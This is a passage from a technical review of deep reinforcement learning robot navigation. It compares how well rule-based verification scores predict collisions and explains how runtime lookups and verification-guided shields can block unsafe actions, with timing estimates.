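| Handwritten rules | 73 | 84 | 84.9 | 8.2 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 86 | 94 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Collision penalty | 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

Training on the handwritten rules gave the second-best score on those rules in both environments, but led to about 35 times as many collisions in the new arena as training with the collision penalty. The other three methods, which did not train on the handwritten rules, rank in the same order by score and by collisions. These results fit the idea that the score tracks safety until it becomes the training target. However, the two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and the differences between the methods' collision counts are small compared with the spread between runs.

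Marzari and colleagues don't explain the 84.9 collisions. One bad training run is an unlikely cause, because the standard deviation over ten runs was only 28.6. The new arena may have contained situations that the handwritten rules did not cover. The robots could also get stuck in obstacles, which would turn one mistake into many recorded collisions.

Marchesini and colleagues got more favourable results, possibly because their program added a property after each collision. Without this step, on average fewer than one handwritten rule applied in the unsafe situations their robot encountered. The two studies used the same type of robot but different laser readings and rules, so the comparison only suggests that the added properties explain the more favourable results.

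The studies offer several remedies:

- Collect properties from collisions, as CROP does. This has the best experimental support, since CROP had the fewest collisions and reached the most targets.
- Make the preconditions wider. Marchesini and colleagues got better results when the preconditions covered every possible target position than when they used small boxes of fixed size. Even the small boxes worked better than a collision penalty.
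- Measure progress as well as safety. The loop checks and bravery score of Amir and colleagues identify policies that avoid collisions by doing too little.

An engineer can also keep some properties out of training and use them only for the final score. The CROP results are encouraging because the policy with the best score had never trained on the rules used to score it. No experiment has yet tested whether holding back properties makes the score a better predictor of collisions.

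### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

Engineers can leave the policy unchanged and intervene only when it receives an input on which it may break a rule. ProVe returns a list of the violating boxes along with the violation rate. At each step, a controller can check whether the current input lies in one of these boxes and replace the policy's action if it does. Corsi and colleagues proposed this in 2021. For their mechanical arm, the lookup took less than 0.01 seconds when the violation rate was low and about 1.02 seconds when it was 12 per cent.

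A controller that makes ten decisions a second has 0.1 seconds for each, so the lookup would be fast enough at the low violation rate but far too slow at 12 per cent. The violation rate is useful here even if it is a poor guide to accidents, because a policy with few unsafe regions is usually easier to guard. But a better program could probably search much faster. Comparing an input with 60,000 boxes in twelve dimensions takes at most 1.44 million simple comparisons, which a modern processor can do in a few milliseconds.

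The guard must also cover the undecided boxes, since the network may break the rule there. How often the guard intervenes depends on how often the robot receives inputs in the guarded boxes.

The lookup can detect a dangerous input, but something else has to choose a safe action. A shield is a program that checks the policy's action against a specification and replaces it if necessary. Shields usually check every decision, which can take far longer than running the policy itself. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this cost by running the shield only where the policy may be unsafe:

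1. A probabilistic verifier divides the inputs into apparently safe and unsafe regions.
2. A formal verifier rechecks the apparently safe regions.
3. A clustering program groups the unsafe regions, of which there can be about 60,000.
4. Another program describes each group with a compact formula.
5. While the robot is running, the controller evaluates these formulas and calls the shield only if the input lies in one of the groups.

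A group may include some safe inputs between the unsafe ones. This makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the protection.

In one test, the overhead fell from a factor of 40.0 with the shield always on to 14.1 with the new method, a reduction of about two thirds. The savings depend on the policy. If the lookup takes time L, the shield takes time S, and a share a of the inputs lies in the stored regions, the average extra time per decision is

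L + aS.

With a lookup of 1 millisecond, a shield that takes 100 milliseconds and a = 5 per cent, the average time is 6 milliseconds instead of 100. If a is close to 1, the lookup only adds time. Finding and grouping the regions also takes time before deployment, and engineers have to repeat it after retraining because the violations may have moved.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the second step. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verifier in their test of robot navigation without a map, so the safe regions there have only a probabilistic guarantee. Even with formal proofs, the shield prevents only violations of the written properties, which may not cover every possible collision. So a robot can still collide in a region where the shield is switched off.
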